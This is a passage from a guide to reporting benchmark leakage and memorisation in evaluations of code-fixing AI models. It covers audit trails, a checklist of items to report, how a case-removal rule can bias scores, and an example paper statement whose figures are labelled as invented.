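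An audit trail could cause leakage. If maintainers publish every function name that the hidden tests require, future models may learn those names in training. Maintainers could instead publish the case numbers and the type of fault, and show the details only to auditors. For a fully private benchmark, the case numbers mean little to outsiders, so an independent auditor would have to see the tasks.

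### What to report

The following list combines Ganhotra's proposal with the checks in earlier sections.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Dates | The model's training cutoff, the date each solution became public and the dates of the runs |
| Benchmark | Its version, the cases removed and the reasons |
| Prompts | The exact text of every prompt, including examples and system instructions |
| Variants | Every variant tried, its result, and whether the evaluator chose it before seeing any scores |
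| Interface | The exact model and agent versions, the settings, the tools, and any access to the web or project history |
| Attempts | The number of answers and rounds of feedback for both the method and its baseline, and the outcome of each case |
| Recall probes | The prompts, the number of attempts, the details recovered and the results on fresh controls |
| Fresh tasks | Their source, dates and difficulty, and the model's scores before and after the same changes |
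| Second score | The score without suspect cases, the number removed and the rule for removing them |

Some of these items won't be available for a closed model or a chat website, and the report should state which ones are missing. If the provider doesn't publish a training cutoff, for example, the evaluator should give the model's release date and treat any solution published before then as possibly leaked.

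The rule for removing cases can lower the second score even if nothing leaked. Suppose a model solves 100 of 200 cases without having seen their solutions, and the evaluator removes every case where its answer closely matches the reference solution. Short correct fixes often match by chance. If the rule removes 20 correct answers, the score falls from 50% to 80/180, or 44.4%. Applying the same rule to fresh tasks would reveal the problem, because the score on those tasks would fall too.

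When comparing several models, the evaluator should remove a case for all of them if the check flags it for any one. Otherwise, each model's second score would cover a different set of cases.

A short statement in a paper could then look like this. The figures are invented, and those for rewording come from the earlier worked example.

> All 200 solutions were public before the model's training cutoff, so leakage is possible. In 15 attempts per case, recall probes recovered distinctive details of 20 fixes, but none from 200 fresh tasks. The model solved 75% of the 200 public cases and 73% of the 180 that the probes did not flag. Rewording lowered its pass rate by 9 points on the public cases and 6 points on the fresh tasks, a difference of 3 points (95% confidence interval −4.7 to 10.7). The model has probably memorised some of the fixes, but these results do not show how much memorisation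 raised its score.
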